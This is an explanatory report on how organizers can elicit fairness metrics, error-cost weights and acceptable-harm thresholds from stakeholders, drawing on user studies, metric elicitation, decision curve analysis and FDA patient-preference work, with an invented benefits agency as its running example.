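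Information like this seems to affect people's answers. In a survey reported in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), people chose among three algorithms for medical predictions. One was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, one for 90% and 92%, and one for 86% of both. More people favored overall accuracy over equality when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be. The equal algorithm was the least accurate for both women and men, which people couldn't tell from a question about tolerances alone.

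### Whether people understand the metrics

Luo and colleagues judged from participants' think-aloud comments that all of them had understood the metrics, but didn't test this. Nine participants said that the metrics and terms took considerable time and effort to understand. One thought that counterfactual fairness and consistency were so closely connected that achieving one would achieve the other. This is wrong because a model that ignores gender passes the prototype's counterfactual test but can still put two similar applicants on opposite sides of its cutoff.

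In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understand fairness measures. In their first survey, 147 people read a plain-language version of demographic parity. In the hiring scenario, for example, the share of women among those who got job offers had to match the share of women among applicants. Participants then answered nine questions about the rule, such as whether it always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). The average score was 6.2 out of 9, compared with about 4 for someone who guessed every time, since seven of the questions had only two possible answers.

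The survey also asked whether people had used the stated rule. Those who said they had used only the rule averaged 7.09, compared with 4.90 for those who used their own idea of fairness instead and 4.68 for those who mixed the two. Of the 146 people who answered this question, 57 (almost four in ten) relied at least partly on their own idea of fairness. They were also worse at explaining the rule in their own words. Saha and colleagues think they fell back on their own ideas because they hadn't understood the rule, not because they disliked it.

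People who understood less were also less critical. Those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.02 on the test, while those who agreed averaged 5.50.

The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four rules about hiring. The link between understanding a rule and disliking it was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.11, so the first survey may have overstated it. Two other results matter more to an organizer. People's own claims to understand the rule had no relationship to their scores, and the hardest rule was the false-negative version of equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified men and qualified women are turned down. The scores for this rule are also the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard five of the nine questions. The equal opportunity metric that participants in the credit study chose 20 times is the same rule expressed as the share of qualified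 people who are accepted. That wording may be easier, since several people in the survey got stuck on why anyone would turn down a qualified candidate.

A survey that only asks which metric people prefer will therefore count many answers from people who have a different rule in mind, and some people may approve of a metric because they don't see what it allows. Asking respondents whether they understand the metric won't identify these people. The survey needs at least one question with a right answer, such as whether a small table of results meets the rule.

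When people get the rule wrong, it would be better to explain it again in another way and record whether their preference changes than to drop them. In the second survey, people with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school, so dropping low scorers would remove many less educated people, who may include many of the people a benefits agency investigates. The credit study is little guide to how much help less educated people would need, because 25 of its 26 participants had a university degree.

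### Why studies find different favorites

Earlier studies disagree about which metric people prefer. Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity fitted most people's choices. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, found the most support for equalized odds. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, found that people generally liked dividing money in proportion to merit. The tasks were very different:

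| Study | Participants | Task | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 online workers for each of two scenarios | Pick the more discriminatory of two equally accurate algorithms, up to 20 times | Demographic parity fitted 80% of people (crime) and 73% (skin cancer) |
| Saxena and colleagues | 200 and 1,800 online workers | Rate three ways to split $50,000 between two borrowers | A split in proportion to repayment rates |
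| Cheng and colleagues | 8 social work students and 4 parents | Say yes or no to three metrics for each of five attributes, such as race | Equalized odds, with 67% of answers in favor |
| Luo and colleagues | 26 potential borrowers | Choose or invent a metric for each feature | Counterfactual fairness, in 31 of 128 pairs |

The disagreement arises partly because participants could choose only from the definitions each study offered. The four metrics that Srivastava and colleagues tested all compare groups, so participants couldn't choose counterfactual fairness, the favorite in the credit study. Demographic parity wasn't an option in the study by Saxena and colleagues, which tested definitions of fairness between individuals.

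The display can also affect which fairness measure people appear to prefer. Srivastava and colleagues showed people ten imaginary defendants or patients at a time, with colors for race and gender, and marked each algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes. To judge demographic parity, people need only the predictions, and can see at a glance if, for example, an algorithm predicts that only Black women will reoffend. For the other metrics, they must compare predictions with outcomes within each group. People in a hurry will therefore probably appear to favor demographic parity, whatever they believe. The researchers also tested a version that did the calculations for people. Demographic parity fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 participants in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers took this to confirm their result, but the cancer figure suggests that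 the display influences people's choices.

In the loan experiments, if the two borrowers' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, the choices were to give all $50,000 to the first, give each $25,000, or split the money in proportion to their rates, about $31,800 and $18,200. The proportional split lies between the other two, so it may have appealed to some people as a compromise. It also has no equivalent for a decision that can't be divided, such as whether to flag a claim for investigation.

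Cheng and colleagues asked about each metric separately, so the same person could approve all three. The researchers described equalized odds as being equally accurate at identifying low-risk and high-risk cases in each group, which is hard to object to. Still, many participants would have accepted unequal accuracy to avoid losing overall accuracy. Six of the 12 participants wanted the algorithm to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore a child's age. Several explained that age matters because a child too young to talk is at greater risk.

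Knowing what causes a gap can also change which result people consider fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of whom had some technical background, to rate systems that predict cancer in two racial groups. When participants didn't know how accurate a separate model for each group was, or learned that the two models were equally accurate, they preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When they learned that one group's model was 10 percentage points more accurate, they tended to rate a system that kept the gap as fairest. Suppose the separate models were right 88% and 78% of the time. A final system that was right 88% of the time for both groups would be better for one group and no worse for the other, yet people on average rated it as less fair than one that kept the 88% and 78%. The evidence for this last comparison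 is weak, and some people may have doubted that the better system was possible. But an organizer who shows participants how accurate separate models would be could easily change which metric they choose.

Sometimes most people don't choose a fairness metric. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked online workers which metrics mattered for a system that matches people to jobs. The two largest clusters, which held 89% of participants, cared only about how well the system performed, while the smaller clusters were generally concerned with fairness. Reporting the most popular metric would leave out the smaller clusters' concerns, which is one reason why combining answers, by vote or negotiation, is a separate problem.

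An organizer therefore shouldn't take a metric from one of these studies on the grounds that the public prefers it. The benefits agency, for example, would have to ask its own claimants which metric they prefer.

### What an organizer has to decide

The organizer must first decide whether to offer ready-made metrics, let people invent their own, or do both. Most custom metrics in the credit study combined ready-made ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. Luo and colleagues suggest that engineers could require both metrics, weight them, or rank them. Requiring both is simplest with measurable inequalities because each metric becomes a separate limit with its own tolerance, although there may be no model that meets both limits. Separate tolerances also avoid a flaw in the study, where people set one tolerance for a whole combination even though the prototype couldn't calculate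 the combined metric. A menu that allows combinations and includes "the model should not use this at all" would cover most of what participants asked for. The organizer can handle other requests through the slower process of turning a complaint into a count.

The organizer must next decide how to explain the metrics. The credit study's prototype gave a definition in words, a bar chart, the calculation, and a picture of every applicant sorted by rating and true outcome. People usually worked through these from top to bottom, but some found it hard to remember the metrics and compare them. People may find it easier to look at two or three possible models with their results, including who is hurt by each model's mistakes, and say which is acceptable. Galen Harrison and colleagues used realistic, imperfect models in a 2020 study of perceived fairness, and an agency's real options will be imperfect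 too. The organizer should also vary the display to check whether people's preferred metric changes with it. The agency needs to know this before it writes the metric into a limit.

Time per person affects the resources a study needs more than any other choice. Saxena and colleagues paid 20 cents for a quick survey. The surveys by Saha and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and many people still misunderstood a single rule. The 30 sessions in the credit study took about 55 hours of a researcher's time, and at that rate 300 claimants would take 550 hours.

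Choosing metrics and tolerances took about half of each session, or 55 minutes for an average of five pairs (about 11 minutes a pair). An organizer with one hour per person could spend 20 minutes on choosing and ranking features, as the researchers did, leaving time for three pairs and a short test of understanding. People should rank the features before choosing metrics, so that any features they don't get to are the ones that matter least to them.

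## Working out limits from comparisons and labeled cases

Participants in the credit-rating study could ask for a 3% tolerance without seeing what they would have to give up for it. An organizer can avoid this by showing people two achievable models, along with the mistakes each one makes, and asking which they prefer. After enough of these choices, an algorithm can work out how many mistakes of one kind a person would accept to avoid one of another kind, without the person having to name a number.

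Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, called this approach metric elicitation. They took the idea from economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they buy at given prices. They prefer choices to numerical ratings because people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale. A doctor may know exactly what the consequences of each kind of misdiagnosis are but be unable to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

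### From choices to a weight

The basic version assumes that the doctor judges a model by a score of this form:

score = a·TN + (1 − a)·TP

TN is the share of all patients the model correctly clears, TP is the share it correctly identifies as having cancer, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Every healthy patient the model doesn't clear is a false alarm, so a is in effect the penalty for a false alarm, and 1 − a is the penalty for a missed cancer.

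The model gives each patient a probability of cancer, p, and raises an alarm if p reaches some cutoff. The expected loss is a(1 − p) with an alarm and (1 − a)p without one. The alarm is the better choice when p exceeds a, so the best cutoff for this doctor is a. The algorithm can therefore find the weight a by finding the cutoff the doctor prefers.

As the cutoff moves from 0 (an alarm for everyone) to 1 (an alarm for no one), the score climbs to a single peak and then falls. This makes a binary search possible:

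1. Divide the interval into four equal parts. In the first round this gives cutoffs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Show the doctor the results of each neighboring pair of cutoffs, which takes four comparisons, and ask which results are better.
3. Keep the half of the interval around the cutoff that beat its neighbors. If 0.25 won, keep 0 to 0.5, and if 0.5 won, keep 0.25 to 0.75.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough, then take its midpoint as the weight.

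Each round doubles the precision for four more comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method based on such comparisons could do fundamentally better.

### The test with ten people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were the first to try this on people, in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They trained a simple model on half of 699 breast cancer records and used the other half to calculate its results at different cutoffs. Ten people compared these results, shown as flowcharts and bar charts scaled to 100 patients. The search stopped once the interval was narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. Participants then compared 15 random pairs, without knowing that the search had ended, so that the researchers could check how often the weight predicted a person's choice.

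| Weight on a false alarm (a) | A missed cancer is as bad as | People | Agreement on the 15 check questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 false alarms | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7 false alarms | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 false alarms | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2 false alarms | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 false alarms | 1 | 87% |

The ratio in the second column is (1 − a)/a, so weights of 0.125 and 0.875 make a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm. The larger ratios are much less precise than they look. The last interval is about 0.03 wide, so the people at 0.031 could have any weight from about 0.016 to 0.047, and so any ratio from about 20 to 63. For the people at 0.125, the ratio could only be between about 6 and 8.

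Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline to compare the 73% to 100% agreement with. Random pairs include many easy choices, such as one between a sensible model and one that raises an alarm for nearly everyone. A single weight of 0.14 for all ten people might have predicted their choices almost as well.

In interviews afterward, all ten participants could say which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. Ali and colleagues count this in the method's favor, since people could make choices that they couldn't put into numbers. It could also mean that some participants had no fixed ratio. The search returns a weight even for someone who picks at random, so the method needs the check questions.

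The participants were all between 25 and 28 and had at least a college degree, but half knew nothing about machine learning. They said the choices would have been easier with a description of how each mistake affects a patient, such as the expense or distress it causes. Without one, a person whose ratio was 2 may have imagined that a false alarm leads to a needless operation, while a person whose ratio was 31 imagined a second scan.

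Later work does not seem to have tested this with people. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds factors such as a model's price and speed to the comparisons, but uses synthetic data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) takes a similar approach to classifiers that can give several possible answers when unsure. Its example uses pictures of clothing and a preference fixed in advance.

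### Turning a weight into a limit

People can use the relative weight of different mistakes to rank models, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. For example, someone who knows that a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm can pick the best of three models, but all three could still be terrible. To set a limit, the organizer has to add up the weighted mistakes and cap the total.

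Suppose that claimants at the invented benefits agency work through the comparisons, and their choices make a missed fraud twice as bad as a flag on an honest claim. In its first year, the model flagged 480 honest claims and missed 100 frauds. Measured in false flags, the weighted cost was 480 + 2 × 100 = 680 for 10,000 claims. A cap of 600 gives this inequality:

g = (false positives + 2 × false negatives) / claims − 0.06 ≤ 0

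The model fails, because g is 0.068 − 0.06 = +0.008.

The comparisons supplied the weight of 2 but not the cap of 0.06. A cap can come from an alternative that people already understand, such as having no model. If the agency flagged nothing, it would miss all 400 frauds, for a weighted total of 800, so these claimants would have no reason to allow a model more than 800. A stricter cap needs another source, such as asking people directly how much harm they would accept.

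Whether the model is better than no model depends heavily on the weight given to a missed fraud relative to a false flag. The model catches 300 frauds but raises 480 false flags, and 480/300 is 1.6. Anyone who thinks a missed fraud is less than 1.6 times as bad as a false flag should prefer no model.

A cap on the total also allows fewer mistakes of one kind to make up for more of the other. A new model that flagged 560 honest claims and missed only 10 frauds would score 580 and pass, even though it flags more honest people than the present one. Claimants who wouldn't accept that need a separate limit on false positives. A single weight may not describe their view at all, because the score counts the 500th false flag the same as the first. Someone who would tolerate flags on up to 5% of honest claims, and none beyond that, already has a limit in mind that no single weight can express.

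### Comparing models across groups

*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the method to models that treat groups differently. The person now compares results for every group, and the algorithm estimates how bad each kind of mistake and each gap between groups is, and how much the gaps matter relative to the mistakes. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, suggests that groups of ethicists or other decision makers could answer the questions.

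The 2020 version counts each gap by its size, so one gap of 10 percentage points is as bad as two gaps of 5. This won't suit people who think one large injustice is worse than several small ones. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues therefore allow squared gaps in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2022), which makes one gap of 10 points as bad as four gaps of 5. A squared score is curved, so they run the simpler search in several small regions, where the curve is almost straight, and combine the slopes.

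They tested this only on simulated users, programs that answer according to a preset score. These tests check the mathematics, but not whether people could answer the questions. With two groups, each comparison involves two models and four confusion tables, or 16 counts. Many people in the survey by Saha and colleagues misunderstood a single fairness rule about hiring.

The result is still a trade-off. If people want to be sure that no gap exceeds a certain size, it is simpler to write a separate inequality for each gap.

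### Judging pairs of people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked people to compare individuals instead of models. Their argument is that people often can't explain what fairness is but can recognize a case of unfairness. A judge sees two people, A and B, and has four options: the model must treat them alike, it must treat A at least as well as B, it must treat B at least as well as A, or it may treat them however it likes. Each judgment other than the last becomes a constraint on training. If A and B should be treated alike, the constraint is:

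|P(A) − P(B)| − γ ≤ 0

P is the probability that the model gives a person the favorable result, and γ (gamma) is the tolerance for the gap in P between two people. If P is 80% for person A and 50% for person B, and γ is 0.1 (10 percentage points), the gap exceeds the tolerance by 20 percentage points. A second tolerance, η (eta), limits the average excess over all pairs, so some pairs can still exceed γ. This average gives more weight to constraints that more judges asked for. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that stays within both tolerances.

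Jung and colleagues tried a simpler version with 43 undergraduates, who could only say whether the model should treat two people equally. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from Florida court records, with details such as age, race and earlier offenses, but not whether the person later reoffended. The students' answers produced 1,432 constraints.

Some students' constraints barely affected the model's accuracy, while others raised its error rate from about 32% without constraints to as much as 50%. The number of constraints explained only part of the difference. Among students who had chosen about 16 each, with γ at 0.3, the error rate still varied by almost 8 percentage points. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of all the constraints accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. An organizer could take those pairs back to the judges, show them how much each constraint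 reduces accuracy, and ask whether they still want it.

The students weren't defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers. Fifty pairs is a tiny sample of the roughly 17 million possible among 5,829 defendants. The researchers proved that a model that respects enough randomly chosen pairs will tend to respect new ones, but they measured their results on the same records they used for training.

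Setting the tolerances is still a problem for non-experts. The students never chose γ, and the researchers tried values from 0 to 1. Someone has to decide whether a gap of 10 or 30 points between two similar people is acceptable, which is no easier than choosing the tolerances in the credit study.

Constraints on pairs also can't prevent a model from treating everyone badly. Jung and colleagues retell a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit everyone else too. An agency could satisfy every constraint of this kind by flagging every claim. The constraints can therefore always be met, but they need to be combined with a limit on the total number of false flags.

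### Labeling bad outcomes

Doctors in the insulin example only had to mark which days were bad. UMass' *Advanced Topics* explains how such labels become an inequality. A bad outcome gets a 1 and any other outcome a 0, so the average label is the frequency of bad outcomes, which the limit restricts. The person doesn't need a general definition of a bad outcome as long as they can recognize one.

The amount of labeling depends on the system. A doctor marks only days that actually happened, all under the old pump settings, so the algorithm has to estimate what the new settings would have done. It can do this, for example, by giving more weight to days when the old system happened to choose similar settings. With a classifier, people may have to label every possible decision in each case. For each past claim, a panel of claimants would mark whether flagging it would have been wrong and whether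 letting it through would have been wrong. That doubles the work, but the agency could then test any later model on the same claims. When a system predicts a number, such as a grade, nobody can label every possible prediction, so somebody has to write a rule to label them.

The method depends on the labels being right. In *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019), online workers judged hints for Riddle Books, a game that teaches children to diagram math problems. Experts had written about 100 hints, each for one of about 540 situations, and the researchers wanted to know where else each hint would be safe to show. There were some 54,000 combinations of hint and situation. The workers judged new combinations before the game tried them on children, so their answers were used to permit or forbid each hint in each situation, not to limit how often bad hints appeared.

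In the basic version, only 27% of the hints that workers approved were suitable, as judged by one of the researchers. Almost three times as much training made no difference (25%). The share rose when the researchers added fake hints that suited no situation and excluded workers who approved them. It rose much more when they also required a written explanation for every "yes" but not for a "no", which made careless approval more work than careless rejection. The share then reached 87% in one experiment and 73% in another, though these figures are based on only 15 and 11 approvals.

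Workers who wrote general rules from drop-down menus got 41% of their approvals right, compared with 24% for workers who judged case by case. They also approved more than four times as many combinations for about the same money. The researchers didn't require explanations in this comparison, so it isn't clear which method is better when each is done as well as possible.

Even 87% is a poor result for a safety limit. If a game showed all approved hints equally often, 13% of the hints children saw would be unsuitable. The game would exceed a 5% limit without ever showing a hint the workers had rejected. Claimants have more reason to be careful than online workers paid by the task, but an agency should still have a second group relabel a sample before relying on the labels.

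### Inferring limits from behavior

People can also reveal limits without answering any questions. Suppose the agency's experienced caseworkers are trying to recover money quickly. Stopping a suspect's payments immediately would often be the fastest way, but the caseworkers never do it before reading the file. An algorithm given the caseworkers' goal can look for shortcuts they consistently avoid and infer that something forbids them. A common approach is to add the constraint that best explains why the shortcuts are missing, then the next best, and stop when further constraints explain little.

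Many constraints can fit the same behavior. The caseworkers may believe that stopping payments early is wrong, or the software may not allow it, or they may avoid it only for families with children, who make up most of the recorded cases. Numbers are even harder to infer. If no caseworker ever sent a claimant more than three letters in a year, the limit could be three, but it could also be ten. More records of the same kind won't settle this, but asking a caseworker about a fourth letter might. UMass lists learning from demonstrations as an open problem for Seldonian algorithms, so for now this approach is more useful for suggesting limits to ask about than for setting them.

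### Whether people choose the same way twice

An organizer who uses a single session of choices or labels assumes that people would answer the same way next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with decisions about kidney transplants. Participants read about two patients, with details such as how many years of life each would gain, and chose who should get the only kidney. They did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients and details in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another with more complicated cases.

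When nearly everyone agreed on a case, people departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less. In controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues put the average at around 10–18%. Of the 52 people, 47 changed at least one answer. Two answers from the same person to the same question will differ even more often, because either one can be the unusual answer. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, which was typical of the controversial cases in the larger study, will give two different answers about 24% of the time.

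Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. In the larger study, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims to the kidney.

This is a problem for the binary search, because each round moves toward models that the person finds nearly equal. The early comparisons are between very different models and are probably reliable, but people might answer many of the later ones differently on another day. The difference between weights of 0.125 and 0.141 in the cancer test is probably meaningless.

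Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar test with 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers changed 6–20% of the time, again more often in harder cases. Of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks, these 404 were the ones who kept coming back, so a typical group may be less consistent. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent.

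Some participants relied increasingly on the one detail they thought most important. They may have been working out what they believed, which would make their later answers the better guide, or getting tired, which would make their earlier answers more reliable. Keswani and colleagues found that you can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and they recommend also collecting people's reasons.

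Neither study asked about error rates or fairness, and Ali and colleagues asked their check questions right after the search, so we don't know whether elicited weights stay stable from week to week. An organizer can check this with little effort by repeating a few comparisons a week later. Suppose a claimant's choices make a missed fraud twice as bad as a false flag in one session and 1.4 times as bad in the next. The break-even point is 1.6, so the agency's model is better than no model under the first weight but worse under the second. Averaging the two weights would give 1.7, which puts the model slightly ahead, but it would be better to show the claimant the outcomes with and without the model side by side and ask why they prefer one.

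## Deciding how much harm is too much

The claimants' choices showed how they weigh a missed fraud against a false flag, but the cap on the weighted total was just a number picked for the example. An organizer who has to defend a threshold can base it on a fixed number, the system already in use, the performance of a competent person, or the most risk people would accept in return for a stated benefit.

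Whether a model passes can depend on where the threshold comes from. Suppose that before the invented agency had a model, its caseworkers read every claim by hand. Payment took four weeks, and the caseworkers flagged 4 in 100 honest claims. The model cuts the wait to one week but flags 5 in 100 honest claims.

| Kind of threshold | Invented limit on honest claims flagged | The model, at 5 in 100 |
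|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 2 in 100, whatever the benefit | Fails |
| No worse than the present system | 4 in 100, the rate under hand checks | Fails |
| No worse than a competent human | 3 in 100, the rate of the best caseworkers | Fails |
| Maximum acceptable risk | 6 in 100, in return for faster payment | Passes |

### The case for each kind

An absolute cap is easy to check and hard to dispute later. *Endobarrier as a Pre Bariatric Surgical Intervention in High-Risk Patients* mentions an American trial of an intestinal sleeve for obese people with diabetes. The trial had a preset limit of 2% on liver abscesses and ended early when the rate reached 3.5%. Because the limit was already set, nobody had to decide after the abscesses occurred whether the benefits outweighed them. However, an absolute cap doesn't depend on how large the benefit is. Someone who expects to die without a treatment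 would probably accept more than a 2% risk of an abscess.

The insulin limit in the first section (no more bad days than under the old settings) compares a new system with the present one. This kind of limit doesn't require anyone to choose a number, and it allows even small improvements. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect safety, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. But the present system may be one that nobody would have agreed to. If caseworkers wrongly flagged 20% of honest claims, a model that wrongly flagged 19% would pass.

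A human standard suits tasks that people do well but can't reduce to rules, such as recognizing a car in the rain. The hard part is deciding which humans to use for comparison, and under what working conditions. Even when a model and a group of people have equal error rates, their errors can be distributed differently. A caseworker's odd prejudice affects only the claims that person handles, while a model with the same prejudice applies it to all 10,000 claims.

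Maximum acceptable risk is the only one of the four that accounts for the benefit in the threshold. It works best when the same people get the benefit and bear the risk. At the agency, every claimant would be paid faster, but only a few would bear the harm of false flags.

### Measuring what people can see

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, obtained a human standard without asking anyone for a number. About 2,000 online workers looked at photographs and said whether each one contained a car. The researchers turned their answers into a limit in four steps:

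1. Degrade the photographs in one of eight ways, such as artificial frost, blur or noise, at many different strengths.
2. Score each change from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (nothing left to see), using a formula that tracks how people judge image quality. The strength setting alone won't do, because brightening helps a dark photograph and ruins a bright one.
3. Show each image for a fifth of a second, to five people.
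4. Find the score at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

For frost, that score was 0.84. The requirement is that frost up to this level must not make the model less accurate:

g = accuracy on original photos − accuracy on frosted photos ≤ 0

A second requirement is that, for frost up to 0.91, the model should give the same answer it gave before the frost was added. Engineers can test this without knowing which photographs contain cars.

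None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed even though it was right on 99.6% of the original photographs and 99.1% of the frosted ones. For one kind of noise, the margin of error was about 1 percentage point, so a model had to score about a point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. ResNet50 already got 99.5% of the clean ones right, so it could score at most half a point higher on the noisy ones. With an allowance of 2 points, it would have passed. Any "no worse than" limit needs an allowance like this, which somebody has to choose.

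The workers' answers also set only the range of frost, not how accurate the model must be. A model that was right on 60% of clear photographs and 60% of frosted ones would satisfy g ≤ 0, so a second limit is needed for accuracy on clear photographs. The range also depends on the number of participants in the experiment. With fewer, a real drop in human accuracy would become statistically significant only at heavier frost, so the range would be wider and the requirement on the model stricter. Engineers also can't reuse the range for other kinds of image. On a set of small, blurry pictures, people's limit for frost was 0.61.

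Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the exercise with 7,718 people, 14 kinds of damage and 16 object categories. None of the models they tested, which are now at least two years old, matched people across the whole range from light to heavy damage, though a few did slightly better than people at some levels. An average over all levels could hide this, so a human standard may need several limits. The researchers also found that different types of noise affected people in much the same way, so one experiment might supply the human limit for several types.

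The agency could do something similar by giving caseworkers old files whose outcomes it knows. It would have to decide whether to give them their usual ten minutes or a whole afternoon, because the time allowed could change the standard more than the choice of caseworkers would.

### "How many would you investigate to find one?"

Some limits depend on how much effort, or how many false alarms, one real case is worth. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge medical tests by the decisions they lead to. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor should order a biopsy when a patient's risk is 10% or more. Ten biopsies on patients at exactly 10% risk would find one cancer and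 be needless for nine people. The doctor considers this only just worthwhile, so a missed cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies. In general, a maximum of N checks per real case found gives a risk cutoff of 1/N and makes a missed case as bad as N − 1 needless checks.

The binary search in the cancer test needed 20 comparisons to find such a ratio. The doctor's question gets one in a single answer, in a unit that doctors already use. It also works for the benefits agency. Suppose a claimant would have the agency investigate at most three people to find one real fraud. The cutoff is then one in three, and a missed fraud is twice as bad as a false flag. Vickers and colleagues would compare the model with the alternatives by calculating its net benefit:

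net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases and p is the cutoff. Out of 10,000 claims in its first year, the model caught 300 frauds and flagged 480 honest claims, so its net benefit is 0.03 − 0.048 × ½ = 0.006. To this claimant, the model is worth as much as one that caught 60 frauds and never flagged an honest claim. For someone who answers "two", the net benefit is −0.018, and the agency would do better without the model, because flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

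The question is about borderline cases, as the doctor's "ten" was about borderline patients, but people can easily think it is about the average. The agency investigates 780 claims to find 300 frauds, an average of 2.6 per fraud, so a claimant who said "three" might think the model already complies. Suppose, though, that the 390 most suspicious claims contain 240 of the frauds and the other 390 contain 60. The second group takes 6.5 investigations per fraud, and by the claimant's own answer most of those investigations shouldn't happen. An organizer should ask specifically about borderline cases.

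A precise answer often isn't necessary. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a prediction model does better than both "biopsy everyone" and "biopsy no one" at every risk cutoff from about 3% to 20%, and they consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before agreeing to a biopsy. One doctor might accept at most five biopsies to find one cancer and another might accept thirty, but both should use the model.

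When the choice of limit matters, people can look at the patients it affects. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* (2026) reports results for a prostate cancer model at several cutoffs. Raising the cutoff from 25% to 30% spared another 21 patients a biopsy, but 6 of them had a significant cancer. A patient with no opinion about which percentage to use may well have one about whether avoiding 21 biopsies is worth missing 6 significant cancers.

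### Maximum acceptable risk

Medical device regulators have gone furthest in asking people to trade risk against benefit. *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho, Saha and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the maximum acceptable risk for a given benefit from the minimum required benefit for a given risk. Researchers can estimate both with a discrete-choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several ways.

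A question for the agency's claimants might offer these two versions of the service:

- Version A pays in one week and flags 5 in 100 honest claims.
- Version B pays in four weeks and flags 4 in 100.

Other questions would use different waits and different flag rates. The analyst gives every version a score and looks for the weights that best explain all the choices. Suppose they turn out to be −0.2 for each week of waiting and −0.3 for each honest claim flagged per 100. A standard model then predicts:

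share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Version A scores −1.7 and version B scores −2.0, so about 57% of people should choose A. If A flagged 6 in 100, both would score −2.0 and people would split evenly. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore 6 in 100, the figure in the table at the start of this section. The same weights imply that claimants would want payment a week and a half sooner for each additional flag per 100, which is the minimum required benefit.

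An even split is a strange place to set a limit, though. If the choices vary because people disagree, rather than because each person wavers, about half of the claimants would prefer the slow service when the fast one flags 6 in 100. For 70% to prefer the fast service, it could flag only about 3 in 100, which is stricter than the present system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used such a survey for weight-loss devices. In the 2015 study, 540 American adults with obesity evaluated devices that differed in weight loss, safety and other features. The researchers turned the answers into a tool that calculates either figure. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death only for a loss of about 10% of body weight that lasted five years. David Gebben, an FDA health economist, says in a training talk about the agency's guidance that the FDA considered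 the study when it approved the first obesity device in almost a decade.

That guidance is now the FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), which replaced a 2016 version in March. It covers every stage from early design to monitoring after sale, while the old version concentrated on the decision to approve a device. Companies don't have to submit preference studies, and the guidance doesn't bind the FDA. According to Gebben, its new appendix on methods of analysis is meant as a starting point, not as step-by-step instructions.

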